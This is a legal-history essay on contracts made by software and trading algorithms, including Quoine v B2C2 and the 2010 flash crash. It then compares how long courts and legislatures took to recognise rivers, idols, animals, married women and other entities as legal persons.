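In 2017 an English company called B2C2 ran a fairly typical trading algorithm on a Singapore cryptocurrency exchange operated by a company called Quoine. B2C2 was a market-maker, a firm that constantly offers to buy and to sell so that other traders always have someone to deal with. To set a price in bitcoin for ether, another cryptocurrency, its software read the 20 best orders on the exchange, ignored any that were too small, and calculated a price from the rest. It adjusted that price in a series of further calculations, then placed an order at the final price without anyone at B2C2 seeing it first. If the order matched another trader's, the exchange completed the sale automatically.

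Lawyers traditionally describe a contract as a meeting of minds, in which one side makes an offer and the other accepts it. When two programs trade, neither owner knows at the time that a contract exists or what the price is. Under a literal reading of the traditional description, the owners would have no contract.

Courts in common-law countries rarely require a literal meeting of minds. They mostly judge agreement by how the parties' words and conduct would look to a reasonable observer. In 1971 the English judge Lord Denning reasoned that the owner of a car-park ticket machine made an offer by holding it out as ready to take money, and that the driver accepted by paying. A year later, in *State Farm v. Bockhorst*, an American appeals court held an insurer to a policy that its computer had reinstated by mistake.

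Deals that go wrong pose a harder problem. A party can sometimes escape a contract made by mistake if the other side knew of the mistake. A court then has to find out what somebody knew when the contract was made, but when two programs trade with each other, no person is aware of the contract at that moment.

### Electronic agents

American lawmakers addressed the basic question in the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute for the states to adopt. Gabriel (2000), who helped draft it, writes in *The New United States Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* that the drafting committee was formed in 1997, so the work took about two years.

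The Act applies to any "electronic agent", meaning a program that can start or respond to a transaction without a person reviewing it. The drafters' official comments describe an electronic agent as a tool, not as an agent in the usual legal sense of a person who acts for someone else. According to the comments, whoever employs a tool is generally responsible for the results because the tool has no will of its own. So if a company's computer orders parts when stocks run low, the order is the company's. Two electronic agents can also make a contract with each other, "even if no individual was aware" of what they did. The comments explain that the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine.

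Congress passed the E-SIGN Act, a law on electronic signatures, in June 2000. Under the U.S. Code (2011), a contract is not invalid merely because an electronic agent helped to make it, so long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The provision does not explain when an action is attributable, which leaves the question to other law. In most of the country, that is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every state except New York has adopted, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*.

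The United Nations (2005) adopted a similar rule in a convention on electronic communications in international contracts, which came into force in March 2013. Under the convention, a contract made by an automated system is not invalid merely because no human reviewed what the system did. The convention relies on the assumption that a party programs or operates the system, or has someone do so on its behalf.

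That assumption is less safe when a business rents its software from another company. In July 2024 the UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a model law on automated contracting, six years after the Czech government asked it to follow developments in AI and contracts. The model law lets the parties agree on how to attribute an automated system's actions. If they have not agreed, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose. UNCITRAL (2025) explains in its guide that a court may consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The user does not have to have known what the system was doing, and cannot disown an action merely because it was unexpected.

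The guide describes automated systems as tools with no independent will or legal personality. UNCITRAL also considered a rule on how to establish what the user of such a system knew or intended, but left the question to judges, who had already had to answer it in Singapore.

### Ether at 250 times the market price

B2C2's software could not calculate a price if the exchange had no suitable orders, so its designer, Maxime Boonen, programmed it to use a preset price in that case. For sales of ether, he first chose a very high number, then 50 bitcoin per ether, and finally 10. The market price in April 2017 was about 0.04 bitcoin.

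On 13 April, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update its own market-making program, which stopped placing orders. The program had made about 98 per cent of the exchange's market-making trades, so the remaining orders gradually ran out. By 19 April there were so few that Quoine's system calculated that two customers might be unable to repay the ether they had borrowed. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which was soon B2C2's price of 10 bitcoin per ether or a tiny fraction less. In 13 trades, B2C2 received 3,092 bitcoin for ether worth about 12 bitcoin.

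Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued it for breach of contract. Quoine's terms said a filled order was irreversible. Quoine argued that the sales were invalid because the two customers had mistakenly believed they would be buying at close to the market price.

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal ruled for B2C2 on this point by four judges to one. The majority thought the customers had been mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about the terms of the sales. Both programs had run exactly as programmed.

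The majority also considered what B2C2 had known, in case the mistake did count. Because B2C2's software was deterministic, always producing the same output from the same input, the judges looked at the programmer's state of mind. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would ever accept the offer, and whether he was trying to take advantage of that. Anything he learned later, up to the moment of the contract, also counts. A trader who notices a fault and leaves the program running to profit from it cannot rely on having been innocent when he wrote it.

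Boonen passed this test. The trial judge had found that Boonen chose the price mainly to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 against unexpected events, and that he thought a sale at that price was unlikely. The judge called this opportunistic but not sinister.

Jonathan Mance, a former judge of the UK Supreme Court, dissented, writing that computers "are outworkers, not overlords". He pointed to an email that Boonen had sent to Quoine at 6.15 on the morning after the trades, with the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought. In his view, if that trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong, a court should be able to undo the sale, unless this would harm someone who had since bought the bitcoin in good faith.

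Quoine made a similar argument, and the majority replied that the parties had chosen to trade by algorithm and had not bargained for a final chance to check the terms. This approach makes the outcome of a trade more certain, and an exchange that wants to cancel abnormal trades can say so in its terms. But Mance was right that the majority's test is very hard to meet. It is met only if every imaginable sale at that price would be a mistake, whatever the state of the market on the day. A programmer who gives little thought to when an extreme price might be accepted may be better off than one who considers it carefully.

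The test also depends on the software being deterministic. If a program has learned its prices from data, there may be no programmer who chose a price for reasons a court can examine. The trial judge expected the law to develop for AI that might be said to have "a mind of its own". Mance's test does not depend on the programmer, so it would be easier to apply to such a program.

UNCITRAL's model law contains an optional article that is closer to Mance's view. It bars a party from relying on an automated action that the other side could not reasonably have expected, if the party knew or should have known that the other side did not expect it. The article might not have helped Quoine, because it applies only if the parties have not agreed otherwise, and B2C2 did not learn of the sales until they were complete.

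### The crash of May 2010

Contract law can decide who is bound by each trade without addressing the harm that many valid trades cause together. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of large American companies dropped to a low almost 1,000 points, or about 9 per cent, below the previous day's close. More than half of the fall happened within minutes, and prices recovered almost as quickly.

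Staff of the two main US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the CFTC, published their findings that September. At 2.32 p.m. a large investment fund had started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to an index of American shares. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion. The fund had set the program to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose algorithms buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and then began selling them to each other. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their total holdings grew by only about 200. This trading increased the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. It finished in about 20 minutes, whereas an earlier sale of similar size had taken more than five hours.

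The futures exchange then paused trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover. By then the panic had spread to individual shares. Investors made more than 20,000 trades at prices that differed by over 60 per cent from those a few minutes earlier, some at a cent and others at $100,000. The exchanges cancelled these trades under their existing rules on clear errors, so no court had to determine a programmer's state of mind.

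The report did not mention Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London. In 2015, American authorities charged him with using software to mislead other traders by placing large orders that he meant to cancel, and said that he had contributed to the crash. He pleaded guilty the next year. Prosecutors also tried the programmer who had built some of his software, but dropped the case in 2019 after the jury could not agree. Attributing a crime to the user of an algorithm was fairly easy here because Sarao had commissioned the software for a dishonest purpose, although nobody had intended the crash itself.

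### Duties for trading firms

Regulators responded by placing duties on the firms that run trading algorithms or give them market access. In November 2010 the SEC required brokers to check orders automatically before sending them to an exchange. It first enforced the rule against Knight Capital, a trading firm that had failed to install new code on one of its eight servers. On 1 August 2012 an old program on that server sent millions of unintended orders, and Knight lost about $460 million in 45 minutes. Almost all the trades stood, and the SEC fined Knight $12 million.

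Germany passed a law on high-frequency trading that took effect in May 2013. It required firms to have a licence, even if they traded with their own money, and to label the orders their algorithms generated.

The European Union adopted similar rules in May 2014. Firms must tell their national regulator that they use algorithms, test the algorithms before using them and have a "kill switch" that can cancel all their outstanding orders at once. They must label their orders to identify the algorithm. When a firm reports a trade, it must also identify the person or algorithm responsible for the investment decision. The same field on the form can name a person or an algorithm, but the firm has the legal duties. The rules were due to apply from January 2017, but the EU postponed them by a year because regulators' and firms' computer systems were not ready.

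In November 2015, the CFTC proposed rules for futures markets that would have required some trading firms to register for the first time and to keep their source code available for inspection without a subpoena. Firms objected that the code was a trade secret. The CFTC softened the proposal in 2016, withdrew it in June 2020 and six months later adopted three general principles that leave most of the details to the exchanges.

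### How long it took

Automated trading has no obvious starting date. The table uses 2003, when the New York Stock Exchange began to automate its price quotes, which made it much easier for algorithms to trade there. Counting from the computerised trading of the 1980s would add about 20 years. The delays are in calendar years.

| Event | Year | From the spread of automated trading (2003) | From the crash (2010) |
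|---|---|---|---|
| SEC requires automatic checks by brokers | 2010 | 7 years | Same year |
| Germany's law takes effect | 2013 | 10 years | 3 years |
| EU adopts its rules | 2014 | 11 years | 4 years |
| CFTC proposes rules | 2015 | 12 years | 5 years |
| EU rules apply | 2018 | 15 years | 8 years |
| CFTC withdraws its proposal | 2020 | 17 years | 10 years |

The crash probably explains much of the timing, since most of these rules followed it within a few years. But it led to detailed rules in Europe and only general principles in American futures markets, so this part of the law is not settled.

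For contracts, the delay depends on which kind of automated buying is counted. American industry published its first standards for sending orders between computers in 1975, 24 years before the 1999 Act on electronic agents. Companies that used these standards had little need for a statute because they could sign a written agreement first, and the American Bar Association published a model one in 1990. Customers of online shops had no such signed agreement, and the delay was only four years if measured from the first big online shops, in about 1995. UNCITRAL's 1996 model law on electronic commerce already attributed automated messages to a person, and more than 90 countries had adopted it by 2024.

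### AI agents that buy things

Nobody needed to make a trading algorithm a legal person, because a firm already owned it, profited from it and could pay damages. A victim would have gained nothing by suing the software, which owned nothing, whereas a court could sell a ship to pay a claim. Chesterman compares the software to a pen, since a writer is bound even by a slip of the pen.

The comparison is weaker for AI agents that choose what to buy and from whom. Suppose a man asks his AI agent to order printer paper, and it orders 400 boxes instead of four. Under the American Act, the order probably counts as his. If he had typed 400 himself on a seller's website that gave him no chance to correct the error, he could have cancelled the order, provided he told the seller promptly, followed its instructions for returning the paper and had not used any of it. But this right covers only errors a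 human makes when dealing with someone else's machine. When his own software makes the error, he has to rely on the general law of mistake, which protects him less.

UNCITRAL's optional article could help a user whose AI agent orders 400 boxes of paper, since the seller should perhaps suspect that a household does not want that many. Another possibility is to limit what the user can lose. Chesterman mentions scholars who compare AI systems to Roman slaves trading with a *peculium*, a fund that a master let a slave manage. The master's liability for the slave's contracts was usually limited to the fund. A spending limit on an AI agent's account could cap the user's liability in a similar way, but only if it also bound the seller.

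The American Act's drafters foresaw some of this in 1999. They wrote in their comments that programs might one day act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and suggested that courts could then interpret "electronic agent" accordingly. In March 2026, the Massachusetts General Court's version of the rule, *Section 14*, still had the 1999 wording.

Newer rules for AI agents are mostly proposals. The European Law Institute, a private association of lawyers, adopted model rules in 2025 for digital assistants that make contracts for consumers. It is also preparing standard terms for businesses. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) set these out in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, a draft dated 28 May that the institute had not yet approved. Businesses could use such terms without waiting for legislation, and under UNCITRAL's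 model law their agreement on attribution would take priority over the default rule. That agreement would not bind outsiders, such as an investor who loses money because many agents sell at once.

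## How long has recognition taken when the claim was a moral one?

People have argued that rivers, chimpanzees and elephants deserve protection for their own sake, which nobody argued about trading algorithms. Earlier campaigners made the same argument for human beings whose rights the law denied. This was their main argument for recognition, although practical reasons often helped.

For moral claims, it makes more sense to count from the first known demand for recognition than from the entity's arrival, because rivers, elephants and women all existed before the laws that govern them.

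### Rivers and a lagoon

In 1972 the American law professor Christopher Stone proposed giving legal rights to natural objects. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, was then trying to stop Disney from building a ski resort in Mineral King, a valley in California. An appeals court had held that the club could not sue because the resort would not harm its members. Stone's article, *Should Trees Have Standing?*, suggested that courts could appoint a guardian for a valley or a river, as they do for people who cannot manage their own affairs. The guardian could sue over harm to the river itself and spend any damages on restoring it.

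The Supreme Court ruled against the Sierra Club that April. Justice William Douglas took up Stone's idea in a dissent, noting that ships already had legal personality. Kurki thinks Stone wanted rights for nature mostly as a practical way to improve environmental protection.

Ecuador put the rights of nature into its constitution in 2008, 36 years after Stone's article and two years after Tamaqua, a small Pennsylvania town, passed a similar local law. Article 71 gives nature a right to respect for its existence and life cycles, and anyone may ask the authorities to enforce this right. In 2011 two people sued on behalf of the Vilcabamba River over a road project and won. But Ecuador gave rights to nature as a whole and did not make any particular river a legal person that could own property.

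New Zealand has recognised the Whanganui River as a legal person. The Māori tribes along it, the Whanganui Iwi, have maintained since 1840 that they never willingly gave up their rights in the river. A 1903 statute declared that the beds of navigable rivers had always belonged to the Crown. The iwi went to court in 1938, and the litigation continued on and off until 1962. Several early rulings found that they had held the riverbed under their own customs in 1840, but they eventually lost. Under English law, they also had to claim the bed alone, although they regarded the river as an indivisible whole.

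New Zealand's *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017* made the river, with its bed, tributaries and wetlands, a legal person called Te Awa Tupua. In the Act, the Crown apologises for breaching the Treaty of Waitangi, its 1840 agreement with Māori chiefs. The Whanganui iwi (tribes) first petitioned Parliament in the nineteenth century, at least 116 years before the Act. A media release quoted in *Whanganui Personhood* (2017) gives the length of the struggle as more than 150 years.

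Kelly (2020) calls this the first time any country extended legal personhood to a river. Whether it was the first depends on how legal personhood is defined, because Colombia's Constitutional Court had declared the Atrato River a holder of rights in November 2016. New Zealand had already made a forest, Te Urewera, a legal person in 2014.

New Zealand's Whanganui Act received royal assent on 20 March 2017. On the same day, the High Court of the Indian state of Uttarakhand declared the Ganges and the Yamuna legal persons and put state and federal officials in charge of them. The state government appealed, pointing out that the rivers also flow through other states and asking whether flood victims could now sue the officials. India's Supreme Court suspended the ruling on 7 July, after 109 days. The Whanganui Act had dealt with liability in advance, which was easier to do in a negotiated statute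 than in a court order.

Spain acted quickest. Farm run-off had polluted the Mar Menor, a saltwater lagoon on Spain's south-east coast, and in October 2019 thousands of dead fish washed ashore. About 640,000 people signed a petition for a law to protect the lagoon. Parliament made it a legal person in September 2022, and the Constitutional Court upheld the law in 2024.

### Who acts for a river?

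Two people act for the Whanganui River. The iwi with interests in the river nominate one, and a government minister nominates the other. They hold an office called Te Pou Tupua, which the Act describes as "the human face" of the river. They exercise all of the river's rights and must act in its interests, but they aren't personally liable for what they do in good faith.

The Act treats the river and the guardians' office as one person for tax, which gives some support to the view that the real legal person is this pair of guardians and the river is only what they look after. Kurki distinguishes between making a natural object a legal person and setting up a legal person to protect it, but he thinks the two might work in much the same way and differ mainly in their symbolism.

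However, companies and infants' estates also act only through people. Te Awa Tupua now owns the Crown's former share of the riverbed and keeps it when the guardians change. The iwi have a saying, "I am the River and the River is me", and the symbolism also mattered a great deal to them.

The guardians' powers are a better reason for doubt. The Act does not affect existing private property or anyone's rights to the water, and a power scheme diverts some of the river's headwaters. Officials must take the river's status into account but keep their discretion. The NZ Herald reported that the guardians' first tests were the removal of some power lines and a change to the permit for a cycle bridge. Spain's law goes further by letting anyone go to court in the Mar Menor's name.

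### Idols

The Uttarakhand judges relied on older cases about Hindu idols, which have long held property under Indian law. Worshippers give land or money to the deity, and a manager called a shebait looks after the property.

The best-known decision is *Mullick v. Mullick* (1925), from the Privy Council, then the final court of appeal for British India. Members of a Calcutta family took turns worshipping an idol and disagreed about whether one of them could move it to his own house during his turn. Lord Shaw held that the idol was a "juristic entity" that could sue and be sued, not a household object. Since every member of the family had a stake in the outcome, he wanted the court to appoint a disinterested person to represent the idol.

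In 1925 Lord Shaw described the rule that a Hindu idol is a legal person as long established, so the date of his famous statement doesn't show how long recognition took. The reasons for the rule are also partly practical. In 2019 India's Supreme Court ruled for the deity Ram in a dispute over a holy site at Ayodhya but refused to make the land itself a legal person. It explained that an idol's legal personality protects the purpose for which worshippers gave the property. Legal personality also brings obligations, and the same court had held in 1969 that an idol can owe income tax.

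### Chimpanzees and elephants

Since December 2013 an American organisation, the Nonhuman Rights Project, has asked courts to free particular chimpanzees and elephants by habeas corpus, the procedure that makes a jailer justify holding a prisoner. It has not yet won a case. In 2014 a New York appeals court said that a legal person must be able to bear duties as well as hold rights. The Project replied that many of the scholars the court had cited thought a legal person needed only one of these abilities. Kurki adds that the court's definition would exclude infants.

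The most fully argued case concerned Happy, an Asian elephant who had lived at the Bronx Zoo for 45 years and was the first elephant to recognise herself in a mirror. The zoo kept her apart from its only other elephant because the two did not get on, and the Nonhuman Rights Project wanted her moved to a sanctuary. *Happy the elephant loses legal bid for human rights* (King, 2022) reports that New York's highest court rejected the Project's case by five votes to two.

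Chief Judge Janet DiFiore, in *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Breheny* (2022), accepted that elephants are intelligent and self-aware but thought this irrelevant, because habeas corpus protects humans "because they are humans". She also noted that the Project wanted the elephant moved to a different kind of captivity, not released. Companies are legal persons, but they bear duties, and they too cannot use habeas corpus, since nobody can lock them up. Above all, she feared the consequences for farming, medical research and pet ownership, because the court had no clear standard for deciding which species would come next.

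Judge Rowan Wilson dissented. In his view it didn't matter whether Happy was a "person", because courts had used habeas corpus to free enslaved people whom the law treated as property. Courts had also used it to move children from one home to another, so he thought it could be used to transfer Happy. He noted that infants have rights without duties. He also argued that a hearing for Happy would not free any other animal, and that no one could produce the same evidence for an ant. Judge Jenny Rivera, also dissenting, wrote, "A gilded cage is still a cage", and would have let any autonomous being challenge its captivity.

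Wilson is more convincing than DiFiore about duties and transfers, and her main reason comes close to restating her conclusion. But she found a weakness in his position. He would have judges weigh the value of keeping an animal captive against the harm it does, but he excludes pets and farm animals because, he argues, breeding has suited them to confinement. DiFiore pointed out that farmers routinely keep pigs and chickens in far tighter confinement than Happy's.

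The Colorado Supreme Court rejected a similar petition for five elephants in January 2025, without dissent. In *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Cheyenne Mountain Zoological Society* (2025), Justice Maria Berkenkotter relied on the state's habeas corpus statute, which covers "any person". She concluded that the legislature had meant human beings and would have said so plainly if it had intended a change as "monumental" as including animals. The statute gave her a stronger basis for refusing than the New York court had, because New York judges define the scope of habeas corpus themselves. DiFiore acknowledged that they have this power, although she too told the Project to try the legislature.

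Three more state courts considered the question in 2026. In July, the Michigan Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal on behalf of a group of zoo chimpanzees (Pluta, 2026, *MI Supreme Court denies appeal on behalf of chimps in UP zoo*). Justice Elizabeth Welch would have heard it because of the scientific evidence (Coleman, 2026, *Animal Rights Group Loses Michigan Supreme Court Bid to Free Chimpanzees*). In October, a Pennsylvania court rejected a case on behalf of five elephants in an opinion of a few pages. Judge Kunselman wrote, "Chattels have no right to the Great Writ" (*Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Zoological Society of Pittsburgh*, 2026). The Hawaii Supreme Court heard arguments about two Honolulu elephants on 9 November (Angarone, 2026, *Hawaiʻi Supreme Court Weighs Who Should Be Freed From Captivity*).

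Courts elsewhere have been more willing to grant habeas corpus to animals. In November 2016 a judge in Mendoza, Argentina, granted it to a chimpanzee called Cecilia, who moved to a sanctuary in Brazil the next year.

American animals have gained some legal protection in other ways. In New York an owner can leave money in trust for a pet, and a divorce court can consider a pet's best interests. Kurki argues that a pet with a trust may in effect already own property, which is one of the more important parts of legal personhood. He also mentions the objection that pet trusts favour the animals people are fond of.

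### Married women

Under coverture, a husband controlled most of his wife's property and owned whatever she earned. Rich families could avoid this by putting a daughter's property in trust. Other women had to wait for legislation, which gave them the missing parts of legal personhood one at a time.

| Year | Place | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1839 | Mississippi | A wife can own property, but her husband manages any slaves she owns |
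| 1848 | New York | A wife's property is safe from her husband and his creditors |
| 1860 | New York | She can keep her wages and sue in her own name |
| 1870 | England | She can keep her wages |
| 1882 | England | She can own and sell property as if she were single |
| 1935 | England | She is fully liable for her own contracts and wrongs |
| 1981 | United States | The Supreme Court strikes down a Louisiana rule that let a husband mortgage the couple's home without his wife's consent |

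Legislators passed the first of these laws to keep a wife's inheritance away from her husband's creditors, after a financial panic in 1837 had ruined many American families. The idea that women deserved equality had little influence. Most of Mississippi's act concerned the ownership of slaves.

In England the moral argument was more prominent. Campaigners sent Parliament a petition with about 26,000 signatures in 1856, and got most of what they wanted 26 years later.

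### Slavery, and how not to use it

Elizabeth Key, the daughter of an English colonist and an enslaved woman, sued for her freedom in Virginia and won in 1656. One of her arguments rested on her father's status. In 1662 the colony's assembly decreed that children took the status of their mother, which closed that route to others. The law of slavery did not arise from judges' puzzlement over a new kind of entity. Slavery did not end throughout the United States until 1865, 209 years after Key's victory.

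A delay like this reflects how strongly people resisted recognition, since the relevant facts were already known. Slaveholders knew that the people they owned could reason, speak and suffer, and some of them passed laws against teaching those people to read. Husbands likewise knew whether their wives could manage money.

Some scholars object when people compare AI systems to slaves. In her 2010 essay *Robots Should Be Slaves*, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson argued that robots are tools, and that treating them as human further dehumanises real people. Abeba Birhane and Jelle van Dijk argued in 2020 that robots are not the kind of thing that could be given or denied rights, and that the debate distracts from the harm AI does to the least privileged people. Enslaved people were wronged because they were people. Comparing AI systems to them also assumes that a machine can be wronged, which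 is the point in dispute.

Judge Wilson's dissent shows both the usefulness and the danger of the comparison. He began with Ota Benga, a Mbuti man from central Africa whom the Bronx Zoo exhibited in its monkey house in 1906. Wilson said that Benga was a human being and Happy was not, but argued that both had suffered greatly from confinement that broke no statute and did society little or no good. DiFiore still called the dissenters' comparison with enslaved people, women and children "odious".

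As legal history, Wilson's argument is partly right. In 1772 Lord Mansfield freed James Somerset, whom a slaveholder was holding on a ship bound for Jamaica. In 1852 a New York judge freed eight people whom their owner was taking from Virginia to Texas. These cases prove that being property did not rule out habeas corpus. They are weaker evidence that judges would free someone whom another person had a clear legal right to hold. Mansfield thought only positive law could support slavery and ruled that the slaveholder's stated reasons were insufficient, while a New York statute freed slaves whose owners brought them into the state. American law, by contrast, expressly allows zoos to keep elephants. The cases in which judges took wives and children away from violent men help Wilson's argument more, because in those cases the law favored the men.

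The history of slavery gives us reason to distrust people who profit from an entity and deny that it has any claims, and so to want someone else to judge. It doesn't settle what a fair judge would decide about a machine.

### What moved each case

| Claim | First demand | Recognition | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mar Menor | After the fish deaths of 2019 | 2022 | About 3 years |
| Wives' property in England | Petition of 1856 | 1882 | 26 years |
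| Nature in Ecuador | Stone's article of 1972 | 2008 | 36 years |
| Whanganui River | Nineteenth-century petitions | 2017 | At least 116 years |
| Freedom from slavery in the United States | Key's case, won in 1656 | 1865 | 209 years |
| Chimpanzees and elephants in the United States | Lawsuits of 2013 | None yet | 13 years so far |

The starting dates mark different kinds of events. Stone, an American professor, did not direct his proposal at Ecuador, so the 36 years measure how long his idea took to reach a constitution. Supporters of the Mar Menor could draw on that idea and several foreign models, and the three years recorded for the lagoon would be much longer if they included the decades of pollution.

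A war ended American slavery. Ecuador was already writing a new constitution, and its indigenous movement had a strong voice in the drafting. The Spanish campaigners could point to a visible disaster, and they had a procedure that let citizens put a bill before Parliament.

In New Zealand, the government had adopted a policy of settling old breaches of the Treaty of Waitangi. Personhood also resolved a dispute over who owned the river. The Crown would not give the iwi ownership, and the iwi would not accept that the Crown owned it, so they agreed that the river would own the Crown's part of the riverbed.

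New evidence about the entity had little effect in any of these cases. Happy's lawyers presented the most, in affidavits from experts on elephants' memory, empathy and self-awareness, and the judges who ruled against her hardly disputed it. Similar evidence about an AI system might have no more effect in an American court, especially in states whose statutes already deny such systems personhood.

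## Why were some entities settled quickly and others slowly?

Scientific evidence did little to settle the status of elephants or rivers, so something else must explain why some entities got a settled status sooner than others. The table below compares the earlier cases. Figures in brackets are years from the start date, counted to 2026 for cases still open. A start date marked "demand" is the date of the first known demand for recognition. Refusals count as rulings.

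| Entity and question | Start | First ruling | General rule | Settlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Nations | 1945 | 1949 (4) | 1949 (4) | 1949 (4) |
| Limited liability company (LLC) | 1977 | 1977 (0) | 1977 (0) | 1996 (19) |
| Contracts made by software | 1975 | 1972 (3 before) | 1999 (24) | By 2024 (49 at most) |
| Wives' property, England | 1856 (demand) | 1870 (14) | 1882 (26) | 1935 (79) |
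| Corporations: separate personality | 1600 | 1600 (0) | 1844 (244) | 1896 (296) |
| Corporations: crimes | 1600 | 1842 (242) | 1909 (309) | 1994 or later (at least 394) |
| Decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs) | 2016 | 2018 (2) | 2018 (2) | Open (10) |
| Animals: habeas corpus, United States | 2013 (demand) | 2014 (1) | 2022 (9) | Open (13) |
| Driverless cars | 2009 | 2011 (2) | 2017 (8) | Open (17) |
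| Trading algorithms: market rules | 2003 | 2010 (7) | 2013 (10) | Open (23) |
| Frozen embryos | 1981 | 1985 (4) | 1986 (5) | Open (45) |
| Rivers and other natural objects | 1972 (demand) | 2006 (34) | 2008 (36) | Open (54) |
| Ships as defendants | Unknown | By 1625 | By 1625 | Open |

Several of these dates are debatable. The UN was the only entity in its class, so a single opinion settled its whole status at once. The LLC is dated from Wyoming's statute, which set the general rule, but owners had no tax ruling that anyone could rely on until 1988. Software contracts count as settled because more than 90 countries had adopted the UN's model law on electronic commerce by 2024, though judges still disagree about how to treat mistakes in those contracts. Slavery is left out because lawmakers were never unsure about the legal status of enslaved people.

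Some court or legislature usually decides a new entity's status fairly soon, but the others can take generations to agree. Nine of the twelve rows with a start date show a first ruling within seven years, and seven show a general rule within ten. Only six rows show settlement, and only the UN and the LLC certainly reached it within 20 years.

### How the start date changes the order

Each of the entities below has a second plausible start date. The delays run to the general rule.

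| Entity | Start used above | Delay | Alternative start | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Nations | Charter, 1945 | 4 years | First comparable organisation, 1919 | 30 years |
| Driverless cars | First tests, 2009 | 8 years | Public driverless taxis, 2020 | 3 years before |
| Trading algorithms | Automated quotes in New York, 2003 | 10 years | Crash of 2010 | 3 years |
| Contracts made by software | Orders between computers, 1975 | 24 years | First big online shops, about 1995 | 4 years |
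| Corporations | English charter, 1600 | 244 years | Rush for charters in New York, 1809 | 2 years |

The alternative dates move the UN from first place to last and the corporation from last to second. The two-year figure slightly overstates how quickly the corporation was settled, because New York's 1811 law covered only listed industries. Neither order is wrong, so an explanation that fits only one of them is probably weak.

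### Demand and opposition

Businesses wanted rules for several of the entities that were settled quickly. Google, for instance, lobbied for Nevada's law on self-driving cars. Ride-hailing firms such as Uber pressed for rules of their own and had them in almost every American state by 2018 (Leenes, 2026, *Regulating the new*). Leenes adds that when companies ask for regulation, they mean regulation that suits them.

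Commercial demand does not always lead to a quick decision. Businesses waited 11 years for a public tax ruling on the LLC. In 2016 the head of Google's car project asked Congress for a single national framework, and Congress has still not passed one. The UN got its status in under four years with no commercial backers. Using demand to explain a short delay is also circular if the delay is measured from when demand rose, as it is with the alternative date for corporations.

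Organised opposition fits the slow cases better. Husbands stood to lose control of their wives' property, whereas nobody organised against Wyoming's LLC bill. The American sociologist William Ogburn described a similar pattern in 1922, in the law on injured workers. American workers hurt by machines had long had to sue their employers for negligence, and an employer could often escape liability by blaming a fellow worker. Germany introduced automatic compensation in 1884. Only five American states had such laws in force at the start of 1912, but 42 of the 48 had them ten years later. One class needed the change but the whole of society had to agree to it, and Ogburn thought the states would probably have acted sooner if everyone had been a worker at risk of injury.

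Opposition can also help a new entity, as it did when objectors defeated the plan to tax LLCs as corporations. And historians can nearly always find opponents once they know a reform took a long time.

### Familiar categories and single authorities

An existing legal category saves lawmakers work, as it did with DAOs and contracting software, but it does not guarantee a quick settlement. English judges could describe a corporation in detail by 1612, yet Parliament took until 1844 to let any business incorporate by registering.

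An entity that resembles two existing legal categories can be harder to classify than an entity that resembles one. Frozen embryos resemble both children and property, and American courts have still not agreed on which category to use, if either. Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, describes the same problem with early railways in Illinois. The state's Supreme Court decided that a railway line was a kind of public road, which helped the company argue that it did not have to fence the line to protect its neighbours' animals. In a later case, the court took the opposite view of railway lines and again ruled for the railway.

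Having a single authority decide an entity's status seems to shorten the time between the first answer and settlement, though not necessarily the time before that answer. The authority answered quickly for the UN and slowly for the LLC, but agreement followed soon after in both cases, immediately for the UN and in less than eight years for the LLC. No comparable authority exists for embryos, DAOs or rivers, and the status of all three is still unsettled. Two cases are limited evidence, however.

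### Disasters and rival legislatures

Some of the quick decisions followed a crisis. The US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted new rules for brokers six months after the crash of May 2010. The International Court of Justice gave its opinion on the UN's legal status seven months after gunmen killed Count Bernadotte, and Spain made the Mar Menor a legal person three years after the fish deaths there. In *Dynamic Regulation Via Investment Data as a Remedy for Law's Diminishing Capacity*, the law professor Wulf Kaal lists the need for a crisis among the reasons law-making is slow.

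Slow disasters seem to have much less effect. Ogburn calculated that, if accident rates had stayed constant, about 300,000 American men died in industrial accidents, a few at a time, between 1870 and 1910, before the states had compensation laws. Even a sudden, widely reported death may change little. Congress passed no law on the safety of self-driving cars after one killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018. Accidents that led to no new law are easy to forget, so the famous examples probably exaggerate the effect of disasters.

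Competition between jurisdictions helps explain why first rulings are often quick. A state that wants new business can act alone, as Nevada did with cars and Vermont with DAOs. But rival states may offer different rules, as Iowa and Wisconsin did with shareholders' liability in the 1840s. Most of the open rows have an early rule in one place and incompatible rules elsewhere. The states did converge on the LLC, but in that case they all had the same tax ruling to follow.

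### Liability or rights

For software and driverless cars, lawmakers mostly had to decide who would be responsible for the machine. Their general rules took 24 years for contracts, ten for trading and eight for cars. Rules granting rights took 26 years for wives' property and 36 for natural objects, and animals in the United States have so far been refused rights. These cases might suggest that legislators allocate liability quickly and grant rights slowly.

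Other rows do not fit this pattern. Whether a corporation can commit a crime is purely a question of liability, yet it took the longest to settle. The UN's right to claim compensation was a new right, and the LLC gave its owners a new protection, but both came quickly.

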